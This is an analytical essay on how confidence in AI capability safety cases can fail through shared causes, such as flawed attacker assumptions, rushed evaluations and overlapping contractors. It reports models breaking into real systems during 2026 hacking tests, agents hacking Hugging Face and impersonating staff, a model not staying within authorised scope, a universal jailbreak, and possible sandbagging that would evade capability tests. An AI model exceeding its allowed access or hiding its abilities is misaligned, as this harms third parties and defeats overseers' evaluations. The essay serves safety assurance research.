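After the elicitation failure, the reviewer would learn most by checking whether the developer's assumptions about the attacker are right. If they are, confidence in coverage moves to 0.90 and the developer has a narrow problem with its methods; if not, confidence moves to 0.30 and the developer needs to start again.

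All these probabilities are invented, and some of them affect the results in ways that are hard to guess. The table varies two of the numbers in the network with a single parent:

| Chance that the picture is wrong | Confidence in each subclaim if it is wrong | Joint confidence in all four | Each other subclaim after elicitation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
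| 20% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Changing 0.3 to 0.6 hardly affects joint confidence, because with either value the four subclaims are unlikely to all hold if the picture is wrong. But it greatly changes what the reviewer should conclude from a failure. A developer could therefore test its joint figure thoroughly, find it stable, and still have no reliable guide for responding to a failure.

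### Checking the oracle before the program

Bloomfield and Rushby use a simplified version of Littlewood and Wright's network that leaves out verification for the software-testing example in which a preliminary check reduced a faulty program's chance of passing from 33% to 13%. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The program has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 50% chance if it is not. Nobody studies the oracle directly, because assessors have no easy way to examine it.

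Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a node for whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it would reveal its errors. A correct specification is testable 95% of the time and a wrong one 20%. With a correct specification, the oracle is correct 99% of the time if the specification is testable and 70% if it isn't. With a wrong specification, the oracle is almost always wrong.

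Requiring testability before any tests begin screens out most wrong specifications and makes a correct oracle more likely when the specification is right. When the program is faulty, the chance that the oracle is correct rises from about 65% to 90%, so fewer faulty programs pass testing.

However, the published table can't produce the published result. It gives these chances of passing the tests:

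| | Correct oracle | Wrong oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Faulty program | 5% | 30% |

A faulty program passes at most 30% of the time in this table, so its overall chance of passing can't be 33%. Replacing the 30% with about 86% reproduces both the 33% and the 13%. With the printed 30%, the check reduces the chance from about 14% to 8%. The check is worthwhile in both cases, but what is probably one mistyped number would mislead a reader who relied on the exact size of the benefit.

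A bad elicitation method makes a capable AI model look incapable, much as a bad oracle in software testing makes a faulty program look correct. In both cases the developer gets the result they wanted, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

Developers can apply Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy by checking the elicitation method before using it on the dangerous task. In the earlier low-score example, a capable model's chance of scoring low would fall from 20% to 7.7% if the developer proceeded only after its testers had recovered a capability that another team had hidden.

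The software network has an arrow from the specification to the program because a wrong specification makes the program itself more likely to be faulty. The AI network needs no such arrow, since a wrong picture of the attacker only makes the evidence about the model less informative and doesn't make the model more capable. A developer that copied the software network without removing that arrow would treat a mistake about attackers as evidence about the model's abilities.

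### Networks that omit the dependence

Building a network takes judgement, and several researchers have tried to make it more mechanical. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a network that roughly mirrors the structure of the safety argument. As Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe it in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, an analyst rates each basic source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The network then calculates confidence in each higher claim as a weighted average. For instance, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof.

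Bloomfield and Rushby object that the only arrows in such a network run from each claim to the claim it supports. It therefore has the complexity of a Bayesian network without the main advantage, which is representing dependence among subclaims. The objection is sound because a safety argument records which claims support which, and a mistaken belief about attackers is usually not one of the claims.

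A mechanical copy of the inability argument into a Bayesian network would have four separate subclaims with arrows only to the conclusion. If each had the correct confidence of 0.78 and the conclusion required all four, the network would give a joint confidence of 0.37 instead of 0.527. Worse, learning that elicitation had failed would leave the other three subclaims at 0.78. A reviewer might trust these figures more than a simple product because they came from a Bayesian network, even though the network only multiplied the four confidences.

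Denney, Pai and Habli called their assessment of the method preliminary, and a copied structure could still save time as a first draft. The developer would then have to add the shared causes by hand, one coupling factor at a time. Littlewood and Wright reached a similar conclusion. They could easily split their two-legged network into one for each leg, but they found no standard way to join two such networks, because someone has to decide what connects them.

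A network can also omit dependence when an expert designs it by hand. The SERENE project's manual provides reusable patterns for safety networks, including one in which safety depends on how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway applied this pattern to two imaginary systems with the same lists of failure frequencies and severities. In the first system the most frequent failures are mild, while in the second they are catastrophic. By the usual formula, frequency times severity, the second system carries about a million times the risk. The network gives both systems the same safety rating because it has no way to record which frequencies go with which severities.

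A developer could make the same mistake with threat models by putting the ease of attacks in one node and their harm in another. The network would then treat an AI model that helps with easy, harmless attacks and difficult, catastrophic ones the same as one that helps with easy, catastrophic attacks. The developer should assess each threat as a whole before combining them.

### A hazard list that hardly mattered

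Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of which used Bayesian networks. They found counterexamples to nine, including three of those five. Two of the other three methods had no worked example that they could reproduce, and they could not build a plausible counterexample to the third from the example available.

Graydon and Holloway's most relevant counterexample concerns a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. This works only if A and B are the only significant hazards, just as an inability argument depends on threat-model coverage. In the original example, confidence that the hazard list is complete is 85%, and the network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1% and left everything else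 unchanged, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

The explanation is in one table of the network, which gives the probability that the argument's premises are adequate:

| | Missing information was obtainable | Missing information was not obtainable |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list complete | 100% | 100% |
| Hazard list incomplete | 80% | 100% |

Even if the list is certain to be incomplete, the premises still have at least an 80% chance of being adequate, so doubt about the list can have only a small effect. Zhao and colleagues called these values "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss them in practice.

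The published inputs contain another discrepancy. The results of 89.5% and 86.4% require a 20% chance that the missing information was obtainable, but the printed value is 85%. With 85%, confidence in safety would fall from 87.7% to 74.7%. That drop is larger, but 75% is still implausibly high confidence in safety for someone who completely distrusted the hazard list.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example shows the danger of using a generic pattern for every argument, not a defect in Bayesian networks. They add that under their own method they would reject the argument before calculating anything, as with the weak subclaim among 20. If they had to do the calculation, they would treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply the probabilities. This gives 76.5% for the original example and 0.09% for the version with the distrusted list.

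Their reply holds for this table. For example, lowering both entries for an incomplete list to 10% would make the network's confidence fall to about 9% when the list is almost certainly incomplete. But the software would not have warned Zhao and colleagues that their original values were unreasonable. They got a plausible answer for their own example, and the problem appeared only when someone tried an extreme one. A developer should test its own network with extreme values too, by setting confidence in each subclaim close to zero and checking that confidence in the conclusion changes.

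### Where the numbers come from

Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that nobody has a trustworthy source for the probabilities, such as records of how strongly a type of evidence supports a type of claim. Researchers usually propose asking experts, but few have shown that the experts' answers are reliable. In one experiment that Graydon and Holloway review, on a method that doesn't use Bayesian networks, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments in words and later rated the same arguments again. Their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category on a five-point scale. Students may be less consistent than professionals, but a one-category difference could easily change a probability from 0.3 to 0.6 in a network for the four subclaims.

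The amount of work is also a concern. Zhao and colleagues' method needs 12 nodes, nine probabilities and a table for each step of the argument, and a full safety argument may have thousands of steps. People who must supply thousands of probabilities are unlikely to think hard about each one.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the relationships matter more than the values, and that estimating the values forces assessors to think about how subclaims depend on one another. They recommend using simpler formulas for most of an argument and networks only for the steps with complicated dependencies. This addresses the amount of work and part of the problem of missing data. An assessor can learn from Bloomfield and Rushby's network that the oracle is a weak point without knowing whether a faulty program passes 14% or 33% of the time.

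The answer is less convincing when the decision depends on a number. A developer that needs 75% joint confidence can't rely on the network's relationships alone, and Graydon and Holloway warn that people may trust precise-looking figures more than an equally uncertain judgement in words. Littlewood and Wright did not anticipate the most surprising results of their own deliberately simple network, and concluded that a purely numerical analysis could have given them false confidence. A realistic network for an AI model would be larger, and its builders would probably understand it less well.

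Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests of whether a method can be trusted. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results, and systems that receive high confidence should later have fewer accidents. The last test is slow in most industries because serious accidents are rare, but AI developers could use a quicker substitute. Before a second team elicits a model's capabilities, the developer could record the probability its network gives to a much higher score, and how far confidence in coverage, proxies and margin should fall if one appears. After enough releases, it could compare those predictions with what the later investigations found.

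Developers should also publish the complete tables in a form that others can run. Readers could detect the discrepancies in the testing and hazard-list examples only because those networks were small and their inputs were published. If a company published only the diagram and the final percentage, one wrong entry could change the result without anyone outside the company noticing.

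## Do shared evaluation teams and release pressure act as common causes?

In the network for the four subclaims, the main shared cause of failure was a wrong picture of the attacker. The same people also usually work on all four subclaims. If one team chooses the threats, builds the tests, elicits the model's capabilities and sets the margin, all before the same release date, a shortage of time or a wish for the model to pass can weaken all four. Investigators of accidents in other industries have found much the same. The evidence from AI includes short testing periods and a test fault that affected four developers, but neither shows that a hurried team wrongly declared a model incapable.

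### How one deadline can weaken four subclaims

Suppose a team plans five weeks of testing, learns that it has only two, and takes several shortcuts that are each easy to defend separately. It reuses the threat list from the previous model instead of asking specialists what has changed. It runs the old exercises because new ones would need new human baselines. It elicits the model's capabilities with the prompts and tools it already has, and it sets the margin from memory of how much the last model improved with extra work.

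Of these shortcuts, using old exercises can make the score too low or too high. But leaving out a threat can only hide a danger, and leaving out elicitation work can only lower the best score, so even an honest team that is short of time will tend to judge the model safer than it is.

A wish to pass can also bias the remaining choices, even if everyone is honest. Suppose five faulty tests inflate the score and five others lower it. A team that hopes for low scores will probably investigate the high ones and fix those five tests. It has no obvious reason to check the other five, so the errors that remain all make the model look less capable. Scoring rules leave similar room for choice. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under all three of its rules, but a team that wanted a low figure could have reported only the lowest.

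Within a single release, the subclaims compete for a fixed budget. But they become positively dependent when the total budget varies from one release to the next, or when the reviewer doesn't know how large it was. Suppose half of a developer's releases get enough testing time and half are rushed, and the subclaims share nothing else. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| What the reviewer knows about the schedule | Confidence in each subclaim | Joint confidence in all four |
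|---|---|---|
| The team had enough time | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| The team was rushed | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Multiplying four confidences of 0.85 gives 0.52, so allowing for the dependence adds only about four percentage points. Learning about the schedule changes joint confidence by about 25 points, up or down. A reviewer can ask about the schedule because the developer knows exactly when its testers received the model and when they had to report, whereas nobody can be sure who will attack a model.

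### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

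He found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, preparing the safety case became essentially a paperwork exercise, according to the text reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Such an assumption can weaken every part of a safety case, because people who expect no serious hazards search less hard for them and accept weaker evidence about the hazards already listed. An AI developer whose previous models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

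A second organisation adds little protection if it shares the first one's assumption. Several organisations worked on the Nimrod case, but they did not expose the error. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the ministry accepted BAE's work with little review or challenge, and that Haddon-Cave thought it unfortunate that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions".

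The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, so a shortage of time was not the obvious problem. Money and attention may have been scarcer. In a later speech, published as the UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave mentioned funding cuts and reorganisation at the ministry between 2000 and 2005, though he identified the underlying cause as a failure of leadership, culture and priorities. Nimrod is therefore good evidence that a shared assumption can ruin a safety case, but it doesn't help much in judging the effect of deadlines.

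The review also blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. This criticism is relevant to a team with two weeks left, because writing the argument takes time away from testing the model.

### The Challenger launch decision

The evidence about schedules is stronger for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had set a flight schedule without providing enough resources to meet it. One early plan was for weekly missions. In 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already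 strained the system.

The commission did not think schedule pressure alone was enough to cause the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission thought NASA might have coped with the pressure by insisting on the thorough procedures of the Apollo programme. But the safety programme had become ineffective while pressure to launch more often was growing. Over the same period, NASA and Thiokol, the contractor responsible for the boosters, came to treat the seal problems as "an acceptable flight risk". Schedule pressure, weaker checks and the assumption that the risk was acceptable occurred together, as they might in a rushed evaluation team.

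According to the Presidential Commission, the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems. They also did not know that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed their minds. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

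Both investigations began with a disaster and worked backwards. Nobody gave the many rushed projects that ended well the same scrutiny, so neither investigation can show how much a deadline or a shared assumption raises the chance of failure. Evaluation teams should still look for these causes, but reviewers can't use the investigations to estimate a probability for a Bayesian network.

### How long do AI evaluators get?

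Irregular is an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities for the largest developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation before a model's release, and that in this time it runs at least thousands of simulations on two or more models, usually the new one and a baseline. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* says that Irregular has about 45 staff and that its tests last days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test.

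A three-day deadline probably affects some subclaims much more than others. Irregular bases its scenarios on real attack patterns and presumably builds most of them long before a model arrives, so the choice of threats and proxy tasks need not suffer. Elicitation is more vulnerable to a short deadline, because testers normally improve their methods by reading what the model did, changing the tools and trying again, and three days leave time for few such rounds.

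Computers can run thousands of simulations in three days, but people can't read them all, and a score can be misleading until someone reads the transcripts. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. A review of the transcripts, partly by AI agents, found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembering code tends to make a model look more capable than it is. A tool that kept crashing would lower the score instead, and testers would also have to read the transcripts to notice it.

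Evaluators working on other questions have had very different amounts of time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total, or at most 18 person-days, to find out why the company's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 the evaluation organisation Apollo Research agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. Apollo's task is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, so its work will contribute little directly to an inability argument about biology or hacking.

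Frequent releases also limit which tests a developer can complete. Anthropic released new models in June, July, September and November 2026. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the bench work alone took eight weeks. A developer could run such a trial on an unfinished version, or alongside other work, but could hardly complete one on the final version of every model.

None of this shows that a longer test would have changed a conclusion. Three days might be enough for a team that already has good tools and a clearly weak model, but testing might take months if the model is close to a threshold.

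### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests by Irregular. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. At least Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. One fictional company had the same name as a real company, which some models attacked.

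| Developer | What the models reached | How they got in | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Weak passwords, exposed pages and a malicious software package | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website | A basic flaw, then credentials for the site | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside company | By no advanced attack, according to Meta | Early August |
| Google | Three companies | Guessed passwords in one case, credentials from a public repository in two | 18 September |

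Public sources show that the four developers used the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026) both name the company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its case had also arisen in an Irregular test. The list may be incomplete. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company would not say whether other clients were affected, and Google's case became public six weeks later.

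Irregular says that all these disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which began with a single evaluation scenario. The claim of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which three incidents came from three different scenarios. The unwanted internet connection seems to have been the shared fault, while the clash of names affected only one exercise.

Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that these events were largely one problem at one supplier, although people had read them as separate breakouts at separate companies. Anyone who counted them as four independent failures of control therefore overestimated the evidence.

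The incidents show a shared fault in test set-up, not a false finding that the models lacked an ability. The models broke into real systems, which gives little reason to think the tests understated their abilities. Irregular doesn't think the incidents reveal much about capability in either direction, since the site with the clashing name lacked basic protections and most frontier models could exploit it easily. The fault also affected very few results, as Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had led to break-ins.

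There is also no good evidence that haste caused the fault. Irregular mentions its short timelines, but attributes the clash of names to human oversight. Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April, but neither company noticed the misunderstanding until late July. Anthropic says both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. More time might have helped with that, but better monitoring software might have helped too, because the break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

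The case still matters for inability arguments because it shows that a contractor can be a coupling factor between developers. Suppose the shared test machines had a fault that sometimes made the target unreachable. All four developers' models would look weaker than they were, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Such a fault is plausible, because in two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude went looking on the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the trouble was a defect or part of the challenge.

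Developers can trace a shared fault only if the evaluator has kept records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that a customer should ask whether the evaluator could identify, months later, which runs used a misconfigured environment. Developers could use the same records to find which subclaims relied on those runs.

Irregular was not responsible for every incident of this kind in 2026, so replacing it would not have prevented them all. OpenAI distinguishes its Irregular case from the attack on Hugging Face and from a UK AI Security Institute test in which the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. In October, after the publicity about Irregular, agents in a test involving another firm,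 Trajectory Labs, probed a research organisation's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Instead of a contractor, the testers may have shared an assumption that a model with a simulated target would leave everything else alone.

### Developers that stopped or delayed

Release pressure does not always prevail. In 2026, several developers acted on bad results even though this disrupted their plans. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked stronger controls, after early tests had left it unable to rule out Critical hacking ability (MINT Research, *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance*, 2026). In September, it halted another release over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which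 OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Other organisations paused work after the testing incidents. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and was not ready to resume most of its work until around 1 October.

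GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, because the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests shortly before a planned release. The first Astra model is another, because OpenAI could have dismissed its perfect exploit score as the result of leaked answers, but it built a new test and rated the model Critical.

But in each of these cases the developer had already seen something alarming, and a rushed team may miss the warning signs altogether. For example, two developers might both stop every release in which testers find a dangerous capability. If one tests for six weeks and finds nine out of ten such capabilities, while the other tests for three days and finds five out of ten, the second misses five times as many, even though neither ignored a warning.

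The decision to shelve the release also concerned whether the model could be trusted to stay within its limits, rather than whether it lacked a dangerous ability. A more relevant counterexample would be a developer that postponed releasing a low-scoring model because its testers were not yet satisfied with their elicitation.

Pausing evaluations can add to release pressure. If a developer stops its cyber tests for a month but keeps the release date, its testers have a month less to do the same work. Official guidance published on 16 October 2026 may make such pauses more common. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies advise organisations to assess the risks before an evaluation and to start or resume it only when their leadership is satisfied. The practices are voluntary, but a developer that follows them will need to allow extra time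 in its schedule.

### The case for a single team

Dividing the work among several teams has its own risks, as in the Irregular incidents. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines provided it. Someone responsible for both the prompt and the machines would have had a better chance of noticing the contradiction. Sabin reports an unnamed source's view about the cause, which was that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. In the Challenger case too, a contractor's engineers knew about a danger that the people making the decision did not know about.

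A single team can more easily see how the four subclaims depend on one another. Someone who elicited the model's capabilities may know that it failed an exercise because its browser kept crashing. A separate team that receives only the low score would set the margin without knowing this. Likewise, a specialist in attacks may recognise that a failed attempt needed only one small correction to work, while an expert in measurement would record it as a zero.

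Developers who evaluate their own models can also test continuously. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that in-house evaluation lets developers find weaknesses during training, when they can still change the safety measures, but adds that independent scrutiny is desirable. In November 2026, Anthropic recommended that measurement specialists and subject experts design evaluations together, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

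These are strong reasons for people to share transcripts, tools and doubts, but much weaker reasons for them to work to the same deadline and decide for themselves when they have done enough. A developer could keep one team for the technical work and have someone without responsibility for the release date set the threshold and the rule for ending elicitation before anyone sees a score. Outside audits could separate the roles further. However, the example of Nimrod's independent adviser suggests that formally separating roles may not produce independent judgment.

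### What would show the effect directly

Researchers could test the effect of time by giving several teams the same model and brief, and randomly assigning each team three days or six weeks. Each team would list the threats, choose or build proxy tasks, report the model's best score and estimate how much higher an attacker could push it. A larger team would then spend several months finding out what the others had missed.

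If time is a common cause, the three-day teams should overlook more threats, choose worse proxies and obtain lower scores. Their estimates of the remaining shortfall would be the most informative result, because a team that knew it had missed a lot could compensate with a wide margin, and its argument might still be sound. It would be dangerous if a three-day team missed much more than a six-week team but set the same margin.

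Existing experiments cover only part of this. McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget but not the number of testers or the days they had, and they did not examine threat lists or margins.

An easier study would use ordinary releases. Developers would publish the number of testing days and staff for each model, and researchers would later record which subclaims turned out to be false. In the earlier example with rushed and unhurried releases, each subclaim is false 15% of the time. Among releases where elicitation proved inadequate, the proxy tasks would be invalid about 22% of the time, because most of those releases were rushed. Among rushed releases, the figure would be 25% whether or not elicitation was adequate. If the figure were higher for rushed releases with inadequate elicitation, the subclaims would have to share a cause of failure besides the schedule.

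Such a comparison could mislead if developers give extra time to the models that worry them most. Longer testing would then be associated with more dangerous findings, even if evaluators had found nothing new in the extra weeks. Random assignment avoids this problem but costs much more.

Researchers would need a separate experiment to test whether wanting a model to pass biases evaluators, because evaluators can want a particular result even when they have plenty of time. Researchers could give two groups of experienced evaluators the same transcripts and tell only one group that a high score would delay a release. They would then compare which runs each group excluded, how it scored ambiguous attempts and where it set the danger threshold. Developers already have transcripts from thousands of test runs, so the experiment could begin without new model tests.

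## Do outside evaluators and reviewers make the checks independent?

An outside check protects against a common cause of failure only if the outsiders don't share that cause with the developer. Two proofreaders who don't know a translation's original language can both find spelling mistakes, but they can't tell whether the translation is right. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use third-party assessments. Outsiders provide it only if they bring methods, tests or ideas about attackers that the developer lacked.

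### A second team with its own methods

A second elicitation team with its own prompts, tools and training methods is the best protection against overlooking an elicitation technique. If the second team runs the developer's tasks, the two scores are easy to compare. But a faulty scoring rule, wrong assumptions about the attacker or a model that recognises tests could still mislead both teams.

The gap Pimpale and colleagues found between low and high elicitation shows how much a better team could gain. To learn how often an outside team beats a developer's best effort, we would also need both to publish scores for the same model on the same tasks.

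The evidence that outsiders find what developers miss is clearer for safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks. But a team that fails to raise a model's score can't tell whether the model could have scored higher, while people who break a monitor know they have succeeded.

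Outside confirmation can also be less independent than it looks. When METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, it relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. If those scores were too low, they would have misled both organisations.

Rival developers can act as second teams too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an August 2025 exchange in which each company ran its own tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. A competitor uses different tests and has little reason to want the model to pass. However, the tests mostly concerned misalignment, and each company released a newer model afterward.

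A second team has to decide how much to ask the developer before it starts. Starting with the developer's best prompts saves time, but the team may then miss the same things the developer missed. It can avoid this by working alone first, recording its score, and then combining its methods with the developer's. Any further rise in the score would measure one example of the shortfall that the margin has to cover.

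### Government institutes and contractors

A government institute may improve threat-model coverage. The UK AI Security Institute, with access to secret attack methods, might know of threats that no developer would think to list. The government also pays for its work, so the institute has less reason than a contractor to please the developer.

The Institute still depends on developers for access and time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in its own tests. The Institute could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. An inability argument has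 the same weakness if a developer keeps improving a model after outside testers have finished.

Contractors bring their own scenarios and machines, which helps if the developer's tests are faulty. But the developer supplies the model, pays the contractor and often sets the deadline. The Irregular incidents also showed that one contractor's fault can affect several developers. A contractor also relies on the developer to prepare the model correctly. OpenAI says that some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability. If a developer accidentally left a filter on, its own testers and the contractor's could both mistake blocked answers for inability.

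### Evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence that the company would not think to send. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The two companies have carried out these promises differently.

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers working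 with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models subvert their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment.
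- Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The access is still well short of an employee's, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Disclosing these limits lets readers know where an evaluator may have missed something, although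 it doesn't fill the gaps.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI for not giving assessors access to its internal messages and for restricting which employees they can talk to. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Her criticism is especially relevant to shared assumptions, because people may never write down what everyone on a team takes for granted.

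Assessments can also miss risks when the developer decides what they cover. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. An assessor who accepts such a list may examine each item rigorously and still miss a risk the developer left off. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

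The OpenAI assessments would help an inability argument mainly by reducing doubt about the model's behaviour. If Apollo found that reasoning about subversion was easy to detect, and Transluce found OpenAI's deception tests sound, undetected sandbagging would be less likely in every capability test. But none of the agreements, as announced, covers the list of biological or hacking threats, the proxy tasks or the ordinary elicitation work.

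SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works more directly on a capability argument. CNA reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. However, SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators have a narrow scope and need permission to publish. Outside reviewers therefore have limited access in an area where Anthropic still argues that its models lack dangerous capabilities.

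When a developer pays outside evaluators, they can come to share its interest in a good result. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

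Reliance on a few respected evaluators is another coupling factor. METR's list for 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two evaluations of models before release and two tests of internal monitoring. METR also has a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. It may well be the best choice for each task, but its staff probably share methods and assumptions, so eight METR reports are not eight independent opinions.

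### Audits required by law

Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says in its summary that the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer.

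The law, SB 315, calls for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor compares the developer's conduct with the requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended.

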